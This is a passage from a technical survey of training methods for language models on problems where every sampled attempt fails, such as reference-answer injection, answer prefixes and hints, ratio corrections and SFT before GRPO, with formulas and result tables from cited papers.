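Some methods keep part of the gradient beyond the clipping limit. The *Step-GUI Technical Report* (2025) describes the same problem in agents that operate graphical interfaces, where a rare but useful action reaches the limit after a tiny increase in its probability. Its trainer keeps a scaled gradient for the tokens in such actions. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) also keeps a bounded gradient, and argues that raising the limit, as DAPO does, still cuts off the gradient from some samples.

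### LUFFY's reshaped ratio

In *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) introduce LUFFY, which puts one reasoning trace written by DeepSeek-R1 into every group, next to seven of the policy's own rollouts. For the teacher's tokens, they remove the clip and replace the denominator of the ratio with 1, so the ratio is the policy's own probability for the token, $\pi$. LUFFY therefore needs neither the teacher's probabilities nor a matching tokenizer.

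This causes a different problem with unlikely tokens. Since $\nabla\pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, each token's log-probability gradient is now weighted by $\pi$, so a token with probability 0.001 gets 1/900 of the weight of one with probability 0.9. Training mostly reinforces the parts of the trace that the policy would have written anyway. In Yan, Li and colleagues' runs, this version improved quickly at first, but its entropy fell much faster than in ordinary reinforcement learning and its lead eventually disappeared.

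Their remedy is to pass the ratio through the function $f(\pi) = \pi/(\pi + 0.1)$. The weight on $\nabla\log\pi$ becomes

$$\pi f'(\pi) = \frac{0.1\,\pi}{(\pi+0.1)^2}$$

which is largest for tokens with a probability of 0.1. The table gives the weights before multiplication by the advantage.

| Token's probability | SFT, or first update after S-GRPO's injection | Ratio $\pi$, no reshaping | LUFFY |
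|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

Reshaping cuts the imbalance in weight between a token with probability 0.9 and one with probability 0.001 from 900:1 to about 9:1. But the less likely token still gets only a hundredth of the weight that SFT would give it. That may keep the model from copying the teacher too rigidly. It could also slow learning from a cold start, where much of the reference may be this unlikely.

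LUFFY did overcome a stall in one test. Yan, Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of mathematics problems, sorted by the length of DeepSeek-R1's solutions. On the easy set, with solutions of up to 2,000 tokens, ordinary reinforcement learning worked. On the harder set, with solutions of up to 4,000 tokens, its training reward fell to zero, while LUFFY's rose steadily. (A later section compares LUFFY's test scores with corrected baselines.)

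### Every group or only all-fail groups

LUFFY injects a reference trace into every group, but the trace's influence fades as the policy improves. LUFFY subtracts the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation, so the trace gets an advantage of 7/8 when all of the model's seven rollouts fail, 3/8 when four pass and 0 when all seven pass. S-GRPO instead injects the reference only when every rollout fails.

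The reference answer is better kept out of groups that already contain both passes and failures, because adding it would make the policy learn less from its own correct sentences and more from a wording it may never use. If two of five rollouts pass, for example, each gets an advantage of 1.22. Replacing one of the failures with the reference would lower the advantage to 0.82 for all three successes.

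Wu, Liu and colleagues compared the two rules on a 1.5-billion-parameter model:

| Test | Before training | Injection in every group | Injection in all-fail groups only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 17.8% | 9.9% | 19.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 19.2% | 20.4% | 23.7% |
| OlympiadBench | 36.4% | 38.5% | 46.7% |
| MMLU-STEM | 10.9% | 9.8% | 18.7% |

The every-group version did worse than the untrained model on two of the four tests, possibly because GCPO's extra term treats every output except the reference as a failure. If the comparison applied this term unchanged to mixed groups, it also made correct answers less likely. LUFFY does not do this, so the result is stronger evidence against using GCPO's term in mixed groups than against LUFFY's design.

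GCPO's current version and S-GRPO both inject the reference answer only when every rollout fails, although Yan and colleagues describe GCPO's injection as unconditional and present the conditional rule as an advantage of S-GRPO. The remaining differences are smaller. GCPO computes the ratio for each token and omits the KL penalty. Wu, Liu and colleagues tested it on mathematical reasoning, whereas S-GRPO is for models that answer questions about images without reasoning first.

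The conditional rule makes the verifier's mistakes more harmful. In plain GRPO, a wrongly rejected sentence in an all-fail group has no effect on the update. After injection, it gets an advantage of −0.5. At the error rate given earlier for S-GRPO's X-ray verifier, about 22% of injected groups would contain such a sentence if the errors were independent. The update would often push the model away from a rewording of the reference.

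### Bare answers and reasoning traces

For captions and short X-ray reports, the reference answer is the whole output, so the trainer can inject it unchanged. A mathematics dataset, however, may supply only a final number, and injecting that would make the model more likely to answer immediately instead of reasoning first.

LUFFY and GCPO therefore inject complete traces. Wu, Liu and colleagues sampled up to 32 solutions per problem from DeepSeek-R1, kept only complete ones with the right answer, and inspected some of the reasoning by hand. They excluded problems that DeepSeek-R1 never solved, so the training set lacked the hardest problems, where injection would help most. They did not test bare answers, so the case for full traces rests on the argument above, not on a measured difference.

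A captioning model that reasons before it writes would have the same problem, because human captions come without reasoning. The trainer would have to get the reasoning from another model or train on the caption alone.

### Whose answer to inject

A correct answer can be very different from anything the policy would write. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Off-Policy to On-Policy*, studied this with UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a model that operates a computer from screenshots. Their expert was Agent S2, a system that has separate parts for planning and acting and can perform some actions that UI-TARS cannot. Even after conversion to UI-TARS's format, the untrained policy assigned a probability below 0.2 to 32% of the tokens in a sample of the expert's runs.

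Their method, BEPA, has the policy redo the expert's work. GPT-4o turns each successful expert run into a short plan, and the policy attempts the task with the plan in its prompt. This succeeded for 88 of 115 runs. The trainer stores these successes and, when all eight rollouts on a task fail, injects the stored run for that task, without the plan. Whenever the policy later succeeds unaided, one of its new successes replaces the stored run. Only 11% of tokens in the policy's own runs had a probability below 0.2.

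| What the trainer injects | Success on training tasks | Success on held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (before training) | 55.1% | 5.7% |
| Nothing (GRPO) | 58.0% | 5.3% |
| Converted expert runs | 66.5% | 1.3% |
| The policy's own runs from expert plans, never refreshed | 69.2% | 5.1% |
| The policy's own runs, refreshed during training (BEPA) | 73.2% | 10.3% |

The third row is essentially S-GRPO's rule with an unfamiliar expert. It improved success on the training tasks but nearly eliminated it on new ones, so the overall score was 23.9%, against 23.6% for GRPO and 32.1% for BEPA. Someone watching only the rising training reward would have missed the drop on new tasks. The held-out figures represent few tasks, since 10.3% of 241 is about 25, and neither the expert nor the untrained policy had solved most of those tasks.

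A similar approach for X-rays would give the model the radiologist's sentence, ask it to state the same finding in its own words, and inject the result if the verifier passes it. The rewritten sentence should contain fewer surprising tokens. It might also lose the radiological phrasing that the model was supposed to learn from the reference, so this approach would suit tasks where facts matter more than style.

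### The danger of pushing down failures

The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so lowering one raises others. Suppose one wrong token has a probability of 0.9, the right token has 0.001, and other wrong tokens share the remaining 0.099. If training lowers only the first token's score until its probability is 0.8, the probability of every other token doubles. The right token rises to 0.002, and 99% of the freed probability goes to other wrong tokens.

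Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *R3L* that this destabilises training when failures dominate and good outputs have very little probability. The freed probability spreads over the vocabulary, and the model's text becomes more random.

Injecting a reference shifts some of the probability taken from failed outputs to a better one. The upward push of +2 on the reference equals the total downward push on four failures at −0.5 each, but the pushes act on different texts. If a failed output begins "The image shows" and the reference begins "Small left", the reference raises the probability of "Small" as the first word. It doesn't directly affect what follows "The image shows", where the only pressure is away from the model's usual continuation. Clipping can worsen the imbalance during later updates on the same batch, because an unlikely word in the reference may reach its clipping limit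 while the likely words in the failures are still being pushed down.

Shi and colleagues' remedy is to give successes more weight. They assign the output with the highest reward a fixed advantage of 3 and leave the penalties for failures unchanged. In a group of five that includes an injected reference, the reference would get 3 instead of 2. Adding this to GRPO raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average reward from 0.720 to 0.807 on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. The experiment supports the general idea but does not test a cold start, because the model clearly succeeded often on those tasks.

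In GCPO's 1.5-billion-parameter run, randomness did not rise as feared. Entropy settled around 0.6, while it stayed above 0.7 with DAPO. When Wu, Liu and colleagues gave every output in the injected group a negative weight, including the reference, the score on AIME 2024 fell from 19.6% to 15.4%. This shows that the positive weight on the reference matters. A more useful comparison would keep that weight and set the failures' weights to zero. Without it, the results don't show whether penalising the failures helps, or whether occasional SFT on the reference would do as well.

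### GCPO's results

Wu, Liu and colleagues trained two models on 9,975 mathematics problems, with 16 rollouts per problem. At that group size, an injected trace gets an advantage of 3.87 and each failure −0.26. The average scores on ten tests were:

| Training | 1.5B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.85% | 65.43% |
| SFT on the same traces | 29.24% | 64.20% |
| GRPO | 36.80% | not reported |
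| LUFFY | 33.90% | 66.47% |
| DAPO | 44.70% | 66.32% |
| GCPO | 47.59% | 67.01% |

GCPO scored highest at both model sizes, beating DAPO by 2.89 points at 1.5B and LUFFY by 0.54 points at 8B. Neither run was a cold start, because DeepSeek had already fine-tuned the starting models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. The injected traces also came from DeepSeek-R1, so they were probably much closer to the models' own style than a radiologist's sentence is to a general-purpose model's. Wu, Liu and colleagues list this match between teacher and student as a limitation.

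The larger gain, at 1.5B, also came mostly from easy tests, such as the school word problems in GSM8K and ASDiv. On the three competition-level tests (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and OlympiadBench), GCPO averaged 30.0% and DAPO 29.5%. This is odd because GCPO adds information only where every attempt fails, which should be on the hard problems. Answer format may explain part of it. Guessing would score 25% on MMLU-STEM, a multiple-choice test with four options, yet the untrained 1.5B model scored 10.9% and GCPO 18.7%, so many of their answers must have been incomplete or unreadable to the grader. A complete, well-formed trace could teach a model to finish its answers properly without making it much better at mathematics.

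The 8B results fit the theory better. GCPO averaged 32.1% on the three competition tests, against 30.9% for DAPO and 29.5% for LUFFY, though AIME has only 30 problems a year.

### Injection in agents

The all-fail problem is severe for agents, because one wrong click can ruin a long run. Gan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MAG*, trained a 9-billion-parameter model to complete tasks on websites and write instructions for users along the way. SFT taught it the output format, but its success rate was 6.9%, slightly below the untrained model's 8.0%. Ten attempts to train it with plain GRPO, including some that started with easier tasks or modified the reward, produced no lasting improvement.

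They then ran GPT-5.5 twice on each of the 407 training tasks and saved its successful runs, which covered 139 tasks. On those tasks, each group had six of the policy's own rollouts plus one or two saved runs. After ten rounds, the model completed 13.2% of 174 test tasks, up from 6.9%. It solved 17 tasks that the SFT model had failed and failed 6 that the SFT model had solved. With six attempts per task, its success rate also rose, from 14.4% to 21.3%, so the model had not just become more consistent on tasks it could already do.

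The improvement appeared only when the model chose from numbered elements on the page. When it had to give pixel coordinates, its success rate went from 7.5% to 8.0%, which is no clear gain. Each result comes from a single training run. The ten plain GRPO attempts also used various other settings, so they are weaker evidence than a matched run without the saved successes would be.

Injection may be necessary only at the beginning. *Can David Beat Goliath?* (Han, Jung and colleagues, 2026) trained small models to answer questions that require several searches. For the first 50 steps, every group came from one of four questions and contained an expert's solution. The next 215 steps used only the policy's own rollouts on thousands of other questions. Without the four solutions, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored zero on all six tests. Injecting these solutions into the groups also worked better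 than SFT on the same four followed by GRPO.

The full method, which also rewards finding relevant documents and resumes promising attempts, got 22.0% of answers exactly right on average. Other training methods with the same four solutions reached at most 20.4%, so the additional techniques helped, but the four examples were evidently enough to achieve much of this performance. They taught the model to keep searching, which applies to every question in the dataset. Four X-ray sentences could similarly teach the format of a radiology report, but they could hardly teach a model to recognise findings it currently misses in the images.

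## Showing the model part of the answer

Full-answer injection rewards the model for text it didn't write. A less drastic option is to show the model only the opening of the reference answer and let it write the rest. For the X-ray, the trainer might supply "Small left", leaving the model to add "pleural effusion, no pneumothorax". The verifier scores the result, and the update applies only to the words the model wrote.

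Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Context GRPO*, measured how much this helps on hard problems from MATH. The success rate rose from 0.091 with no prefix to only 0.790 with the full reference solution in view. A starting rate of 0.091 is not really a cold start, because over half of groups of eight attempts would contain a success if the problems were equally hard. Zhu and Han's figures, from the 147 unsolved problems described earlier, are closer to a cold start. Showing a quarter of a stronger model's solution raised the share of groups of eight with a success from 2.2% to 34%, showing half raised it to 54%, and showing all of it raised it to 85%.

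On a single problem, accuracy can rise abruptly as the prefix gets longer. *Reuse your FLOPs* (Setlur, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives examples in which accuracy stayed near zero until the prefix reached a key step, such as the name of the right lemma, and then jumped.

### Choosing and withdrawing the prefix

If a prefix reveals too much of the solution, the model has little left to learn. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests prefixes of a few evenly spaced lengths before training and keeps the shortest one with which the untrained model succeeds at least once. If none works, it uses a random prefix shorter than a quarter of the solution. The model then trains on equal numbers of problems without a prefix and copies with one.

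Setlur and colleagues call their method PrefixRL. They cut each solution at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length, which gives three guided copies for every bare problem. The solutions come from the untrained model itself, sampled until one attempt passes. (Where only the final answer is known, Guo, Han and colleagues (2026), in *LatentRevise*, instead revise the opening of one of the model's own failed attempts.)

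POPE and PrefixRL keep their prefixes fixed throughout training. A *reverse curriculum* instead starts by showing the model most of the answer and gradually removes it. Zhu and Han trace this approach to 2018 work on the video game Montezuma's Revenge. Performance can drop sharply each time a single schedule shortens the prefix for all problems. AdaBack therefore searches for a suitable prefix length for each problem and lengthens the prefix after a failure.

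Zhu and Han's own method, Monotone Frontier Curriculum (MFC), limits how much of the solution the model is shown, and it can lower that limit but never raise it. The limit for each problem starts at the full length of the solution. At each visit, the trainer shows the model a portion of random length between zero and the limit. If at least half the rollouts pass, that length becomes the new limit; otherwise the limit stays the same. By the end of training, about 60% of MFC's prompts showed none of the solution, compared with 40% for AdaBack.

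| Training of Qwen3-1.7B | Problems used | Average on nine tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36.8% |
| SFT on the stronger model's solutions | 128 | 39.8% |
| GRPO without help | 2,000 | 44.3% |
| Fixed mixture of five prefix lengths | 128 | 45.2% |
| AdaBack | 128 | 45.8% |
| MFC | 128 | 47.3% |

All 128 problems were among the 147 unsolved ones. The comparison with GRPO somewhat favors the prefix methods, because they had solutions from a stronger model, which GRPO lacked. SFT had the same solutions but gained much less.

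### Hints

The model can also be given hints instead of the start of the answer. *Scaf-GRPO* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses DeepSeek-R1 to turn each reference solution into three kinds of hint: the relevant concepts, a plan, and concrete solution steps. When every rollout in a group fails, the trainer adds hints to the prompt a little at a time, from most abstract to most concrete, until the model succeeds. The successful rollout then replaces one of the failures.

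The trainer gives no hints during the first 15% of training, because many early failures come from unfamiliar formats and disappear without help. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 50.9% on seven mathematics tests, compared with 45.2% for plain GRPO. The average fell to about 46% when hints were given from the first step, 47.7% when all of a hint was revealed at once, and 48.4% when the hints skipped straight to the solution steps.

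### Help the model will not have in use

All these methods train the model to succeed with help, but in use it will receive only the bare prompt. Let $q$ be the success rate with help and $p$, as before, the rate on the bare prompt. Raising $q$ does not necessarily raise $p$. In the X-ray example, a model given "Small left pleural" can write "effusion" without using the image, because the phrase usually ends that way.

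Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues give a toy version of the problem. A model can use a shortcut that always works on guided prompts and never on bare ones, or a sound method that works with probability $\beta$ on both. Training on guided prompts alone completely favours the shortcut. Adding an equal number of bare prompts may not fix this, because the shortcut's average reward is then ½ and the sound method's is $\beta$, so training still favours the shortcut if $\beta$ is below ½.

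The example is a little unfair because it forces the model to use the same method on both kinds of prompt, while a real network can tell them apart. Setlur and colleagues prove that the best policy for their mixture of guided and bare problems is also the best for the bare ones, if the network can represent a policy that writes the correct reference solutions without help. The toy example doesn't meet that condition. But the theorem is about the best possible policy, which training may never reach.

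### When the skill carries back

The main reply to the objection is an experiment by Setlur and colleagues, who trained only on guided problems and found that accuracy also rose on unguided ones. They call this effect *back-generalization*. It appeared first at prefix lengths near those used in training, then at shorter ones, and eventually with no prefix. When training used only very long prefixes, the effect was much slower but still measurable after 800 steps.

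Qu and colleagues attribute this to overlap between the points the model works from with a prefix and those it might reach without one. Reasoning models often restate earlier steps, check them and go back, so a model given a prefix also practises working from points close to the start of the problem. To test this explanation, they told the model to continue without repeating or paraphrasing anything in the prefix. As the explanation predicts, the model then solved more problems with the prefix and fewer without it.

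The help also has to be relevant. Setlur and colleagues trained a model on one problem while showing it a different problem with its full solution. When the two problems shared a strategy, the model's chance of success within four attempts rose to 63% on the first and 60% on the second, which it had seen only as context. Training on the first problem alone reached 18%. Unrelated problems produced no such gain. The experiment used only three problems, so the exact figures mean little.

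POPE's main results come from Qwen3-4B-Instruct and 256 problems that it had failed to solve in 128 attempts each. The table gives success on those problems at the first attempt, without help:

| Training problems | Plain reinforcement learning | With guided copies (POPE) |
|---|---|---|
| 256 hard | 13.6% | 15.5% |
| 256 hard, 256 easy | 8.2% | 14.3% |
| 256 hard, about 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 14.0% |

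Plain reinforcement learning did not stall when trained on only the hard problems, so the first row shows only a small gain at one attempt. The gap was wider with 16 attempts, 42.5% against 32.9%. The other rows complicate the earlier advice to add easier tasks. Qu and colleagues attribute the drop in those rows to *ray interference*, in which training keeps improving what the model can already do at the expense of what it cannot. Guided copies largely prevented it.

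None of these methods supplies knowledge the model lacks. Qu and colleagues expect prefixes to fail on problems that require facts the model does not have. Prefixes probably also fail when a model cannot detect fluid in an X-ray, however well it completes the sentence.

### Correcting the ratio

Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues take the objection more literally. They sample with help but change GRPO's ratio so that the update aims at the bare prompt. If $x$ is the bare prompt and $g(x)$ the prompt with help, the ratio for token $t$ becomes

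$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid g(x),\, y_{<t})}$$

The method, Off-Context GRPO, is easiest to analyse with one ratio for the whole text. Let $P(y)$ be the probability of text $y$ under the bare prompt and $Q(y)$ its probability with help, both before the update. Averaged over successful guided rollouts, the ratio is

$$\sum_{y \text{ passes}} \frac{Q(y)}{q}\cdot\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)} = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{y \text{ passes}} P(y) = \frac{p}{q}$$

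The same calculation for failures gives $(1-p)/(1-q)$. If the model succeeds 1% of the time without help and 50% of the time with it, the credit for successes is multiplied by $0.01/0.5 = 0.02$ and the penalty for failures by $0.99/0.5 = 1.98$. With half the group passing, GRPO's advantages of +1 and −1 become +0.02 and −1.98 on average.

Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues see this as fair credit, since a success that depended on the hint earns little. They also point out that the failures still produce an update when $p$ is close to zero. On average, however, that update is tiny too. As an earlier section showed, the average score function over failures is $-\frac{p}{1-p}\mu$, where $\mu$ is the average over successes. Using rewards minus the group mean, the expected gradient is

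$$\underbrace{q\,(1-q)\,\frac{p}{q}\,\mu}_{\text{successes}} \;+\; \underbrace{(1-q)(-q)\,\frac{1-p}{1-q}\left(-\frac{p}{1-p}\,\mu\right)}_{\text{failures}} \;=\; p\,\mu$$

This is the gradient of the bare success rate. At $p = 0.01$ it is a hundredth of $\mu$ for any $q$. An exact correction therefore restores the small signal that the help was supposed to replace.

Guidance still helps somewhat, because the estimate depends less on luck. A hundred unguided rollouts contain one success on average, with a weight of 1, while a hundred guided rollouts contain fifty, with an average weight of 0.02. The expected total weight is the same, but the guided batch almost always contains a success.

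The actual trainer is less exact because it computes and clips a separate ratio for each token. If a successful 40-token text has a whole-text ratio of 0.02 and the help affected every token equally, each token would keep about 91% of its credit. If the help mattered for only one word, such as "effusion", that word would keep 2% of its credit and the others nearly all of theirs. The model would learn least from the word it most needed help with, much as in LUFFY before reshaping.

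### Results with and without the correction

Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct on MATH problems that each model had failed to solve in 64 attempts. They compared Off-Context GRPO with their own versions of POPE, PrefixRL and BREAD, which chooses its prefixes during training. Each cell gives the average first-attempt score on three mathematics tests, then the unaided score on the hard training problems.

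| Training | 7B | 3B | 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 27.8% / 1.0% | 23.5% / 1.0% | 17.6% / 1.8% |
| PrefixRL | 28.4% / 4.0% | 23.4% / 4.5% | 16.4% / 2.0% |
| BREAD | 29.5% / 5.7% | 22.7% / 4.7% | 17.5% / 2.4% |
| POPE | 30.3% / 6.8% | 24.0% / 6.1% | 17.9% / 2.9% |
| Off-Context GRPO, fixed prefixes | 31.7% / 6.2% | 25.2% / 1.3% | 19.4% / 2.5% |

With a 7B model, Off-Context GRPO beat plain GRPO by 3.9 points and beat POPE by 1.4. About two-thirds of the 3.9 points came from one test, Gaokao2023, where results also varied most between runs.

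With the smaller models, PrefixRL and BREAD scored below plain GRPO on the tests, though POPE did not. Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues suggest that small models cannot apply what they learn from partial answers when given only the prompt. Size alone probably doesn't explain the results, since POPE originally used a model with 4 billion parameters, and MFC scored 34.0% against GRPO's 31.3% with a model of only 0.6 billion. Both models came from the newer Qwen3 family, whose longer reasoning and more frequent backtracking may matter more than size. The 3B and 1.5B results also come from single runs, and some of the differences are only a tenth of a point.

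The scores on the hard training problems fit the calculation above better than the test averages do. At 3B, Off-Context GRPO solved 1.3% of them, hardly more than plain GRPO, while POPE solved 6.1%. The correction seems to have removed most of what the model could have learned from the help on those problems. Off-Context GRPO's higher test scores must have come from something else, perhaps general problem-solving habits or better formatting.

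Zhang, Wu and colleagues tested the same corrected ratio with their hints and got the opposite ranking. The corrected ratio averaged 47.3% on the tests, above plain GRPO's 45.2% but below the 50.9% they reached by keeping the hint in both halves of the ratio. It also fell outside the clipping limits much more often. Each of their groups contained one success produced with a hint among failures produced without one, whereas in Off-Context GRPO the model gets help on every attempt in a group. The two results are therefore not directly comparable, and the case for correcting the ratio remains unsettled.

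Leaving the help out of both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio is worse, because guided rollouts are then treated as if they had come from the bare prompt. When Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues did this, the gradient spiked and the reward collapsed. BEPA, described in the previous section, also removes the plan before training on a guided success, yet it worked. One difference is that BEPA adds only one success to an all-fail group, whereas in the runs that collapsed, guided failures also received negative advantages, which can destabilise training.

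### RCPA's schedule for short visual answers

The experiments so far all involve mathematics with long written solutions. Reinforced Curriculum Pre-Alignment (RCPA) applies prefixes to captions, short geometry answers and X-ray descriptions, which the model writes without reasoning first. Yan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforced Curriculum Pre-Alignment for Domain-Adaptive VLMs*, set the prefix length at step $s$ of $S$ to

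$$k(s) = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \sigma\frac{s}{S}\right)\cdot |y|$$

where $|y|$ is the length of the reference answer and $\sigma$ is 16. At first the model sees the whole answer and only has to stop. The prefix then shrinks steadily and disappears after a sixteenth of the steps. In one pass through OpenI's 5,423 training images, only about the first 339 would come with any help. The loss covers only the words after the prefix.

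The reward is +1 if a similarity score exceeds a threshold and −1 otherwise. Closeness in meaning makes up 60% of the score, factual consistency 28% and matching named items 12%. The threshold rises from 0.7 to 0.8 as the prefix shrinks. A sentence with full marks for meaning and named items but none for factual consistency would score 0.72, so it would pass at the start and fail later.

RCPA also weights each group by $1/(1.5 + \bar r)$, where $\bar r$ is its mean reward. This gives an all-fail group five times the weight of an all-pass group, but the advantages in both are still zero, so only the prefix and the lower threshold can help when every attempt fails. In Yan, Yang and colleagues' tests on captions, these two together contributed more than the weighting.

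The schedule teaches an answer from the end backwards. For the X-ray sentence, the model would practise producing "no pneumothorax" before it had to produce "small" and "left". It makes sense to start with the last words because they depend on fewer new decisions. But the schedule is the same for every image and does not adjust to the model's success. If the model still cannot find the fluid when the prefix runs out, it faces the cold start again, whereas under MFC it would still get help. RCPA nevertheless came close to full fine-tuning on its target tasks, as a later section describes.

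### Texts with many valid openings

A caption or report can begin in many acceptable ways, and a prefix shows only one. This restricts the model less than injection or SFT does, because the update does not push the model to write the prefix itself. When a prompt has no prefix, the model can keep its own opening. In one of Setlur and colleagues' experiments, the model moved away from the theorem named in many of its prefixes and learned to use another.

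Practice after one opening may not help after another, so a model that has learned to continue "Small left" may not do as well after "There is fluid". In mathematics, restating and backtracking seem to help a model apply what it learned from one opening to another, but a one-sentence caption has no room for either. Training on short answers therefore depends more on removing the prefix completely while the model is still succeeding, so that it also learns to choose an opening.

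Varying the prefix should also help. COCO has several human captions for each image, and the trainer could take openings from all of them. For X-rays, a hint about content, such as "there is fluid on one side", would leave the wording open but still require the model to identify the side. It would also avoid revealing the first few words, which often contain most of the finding in a radiology sentence.

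## Fine-tuning on reference answers first, then reinforcement learning

The two-stage pipeline starts with SFT on the reference answers, which teaches the model to write answers that sometimes pass. GRPO then trains the model only on its own attempts at the bare prompt, so there is no prefix to withdraw.

### Why SFT does not need a lucky sample

Because SFT takes its text from the dataset, its gradient does not depend on sampling a success. At each position, the loss pushes up the model's score for the reference token with a strength of

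$$1 - \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x,\, y^*_{<t})$$

If the model gives the reference word "left" a probability of 0.02, the SFT gradient on that word's logit has size 0.98. If the probability is 0.9, the size is only 0.1. SFT therefore pushes hardest on the reference words the model is least likely to write, while a policy gradient gets almost no signal from them because the model rarely samples them.

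Small improvements per token also compound quickly. In the earlier 40-token example, a 0.8 chance that each token is acceptable gave a success rate of 0.013%. Raising that chance to 0.95 increases the success rate to 12.9%, and the share of groups of eight with at least one success goes from about 0.1% to 67%.

During SFT the model always continues a correct text, but in use it continues its own text, mistakes included. The second stage can correct this mismatch, which was one motive for MIXER, an early form of the pipeline. Ranzato and colleagues introduced MIXER in 2015 for small recurrent networks that wrote summaries, translations and image captions. It started with ordinary supervised training. It then trained the model on the last few words of each text with REINFORCE and on the earlier words with the supervised loss, and moved the boundary toward the beginning until REINFORCE covered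 the whole text. RCPA shrinks its prefix in the same order, but MIXER also trained the model to write the prefix.

### The procedure

1. Collect demonstrations and run the verifier on them. Any reference answer that the verifier rejects needs fixing or removing, because SFT would otherwise teach the model to write text that earns 0. If the dataset has several good wordings for one prompt, keep them all.
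2. Fine-tune on the demonstrations and save a checkpoint at least once per epoch, meaning one pass through the data.
3. Sample from each checkpoint on prompts that were not in the demonstrations, with the settings planned for GRPO. Count the all-fail, all-pass and mixed groups.
4. Start GRPO from a checkpoint with many mixed groups. If there is a KL penalty, this checkpoint becomes the reference policy.

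Step 3 uses new prompts because the model may have memorised the answers to the old ones. It also requires sampling answers from the model, since the usual SFT measurements can mislead. In one healthy run that Verma describes, on a few hundred worked solutions, the loss fell from 1.286 to 0.307 in 313 steps, and the share of tokens the model predicted correctly rose from 75.4% to 93.3%. Both numbers are measured by giving the model the correct preceding text before it predicts each token, so a model can do well on them and still write unusable answers by itself.

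The same samples can help choose the prompts for GRPO. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu (2026) sampled 16 programs per problem from a checkpoint midway through SFT and kept only the problems where 1 to 14 of the programs passed.

### Code in rarely used languages

Programming languages with little public code come close to a true cold start, because one unfamiliar piece of syntax makes the whole program fail. In *Selective Left-Shift*, Samaraweera, Supun and Perera (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write Julia, a scientific computing language, and Ballerina, a network services language that is nearly absent from training data.

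Larger models wrote solutions to simple problems, and each program was run against tests. A failed program went back to the model that wrote it, along with the error message or a failed test. Only programs that passed every test became demonstrations, which gave fewer than 1,000 examples per language. After four epochs of SFT, the model was trained with GRPO on about 500 problems, sampling eight solutions per problem.

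The GRPO reward gave partial credit for each test passed and a little for code that compiled. But if no program in a group earned the full reward, the trainer set every advantage in that group to zero to avoid reinforcing the least bad failure. Such groups therefore gave no learning signal, as with a strict binary verifier, and the run depended on SFT to make the model capable of producing successful programs.

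| Qwen3-8B, first attempt | Julia, basic problems | Julia, hard problems | Ballerina, basic problems | Ballerina, hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.0% | 9.0% | 4.4% | 2.9% |
| After SFT | 57.9% | 18.8% | 56.0% | 9.9% |
| After SFT and GRPO | 68.6% | 39.2% | 49.7% | 25.0% |

On basic Julia problems, SFT cut the share of programs that failed to compile from 45.9% to 0.6%, while the share that ran but gave the wrong output rose from 2.5% to 27.7%. SFT had taught the model the language, leaving its algorithms for GRPO to improve. Elsewhere the paper gives 28.3% for the first Julia score and 63.5% for the last, so the exact gains are uncertain. GRPO lowered the score on basic Ballerina problems by about 10 problems out of 159.

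The choice of problems for GRPO mattered as much as the SFT. When GRPO used 500 problems of random difficulty instead of the selected ones, the fine-tuned model scored 52.2% on basic Julia afterward, worse than before GRPO.

Samaraweera and colleagues conclude that SFT is necessary before reinforcement learning, but their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence that the pipeline works. Their only GRPO run without SFT was on Julia, using the random problems. They report that its rewards were noisy but give no final score. Agnostics, an earlier project that trained the same model on Julia by reinforcement learning alone, reached 61% on the basic problems and 25% on the hard ones, both higher than SFT alone. Julia was therefore evidently not a cold start for this model. Ballerina nearly was, but Samaraweera and colleagues report no run without SFT on that language.

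### Too little SFT

Aphale and Liu calculate the success rate below which more than half of all groups give no signal, by setting the earlier formula $p^G + (1-p)^G$ equal to ½:

| Group size $G$ | Success rate at which half the groups give no signal |
|---|---|
| 4 | 15.9% |
| 8 | 8.3% |
| 16 | 4.2% |
| 32 | 2.1% |

The threshold is roughly $0.69/G$. This is a reasonable minimum to reach by the end of SFT, though the model in Verma's healthy 32-billion-parameter run learned with fewer mixed groups.

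### Too much SFT

The SFT loss reaches its minimum when the model gives every reference token a probability of 1, as *SED-SFT* (2026) points out. With one reference per image, such a model always writes the same sentence for the same image. Its rollouts for that image then all pass or all fail, so GRPO has no reward differences to learn from. *SED-SFT* adds a term that rewards spreading probability over several tokens, and switches it off at positions where few continuations make sense.

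Aphale and Liu tested the effect by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Coder-3B for 1 to 5.8 epochs and running the same 400 steps of GRPO from each checkpoint. The reward was 2 if a program passed all its tests and 0 otherwise. Pass@10 is the chance that at least one of ten programs is correct.

| SFT epochs | First-attempt success before GRPO | Best pass@10 during GRPO | Pass@10 before GRPO, larger sample | Pass@10 after GRPO, larger sample |
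|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 15.1% | 80.6% | 66.3% | 59.7% |
| 1.9 | 16.3% | 75.0% | 66.0% | 64.3% |
| 2.9 | 15.9% | 67.1% | 65.5% | 59.4% |
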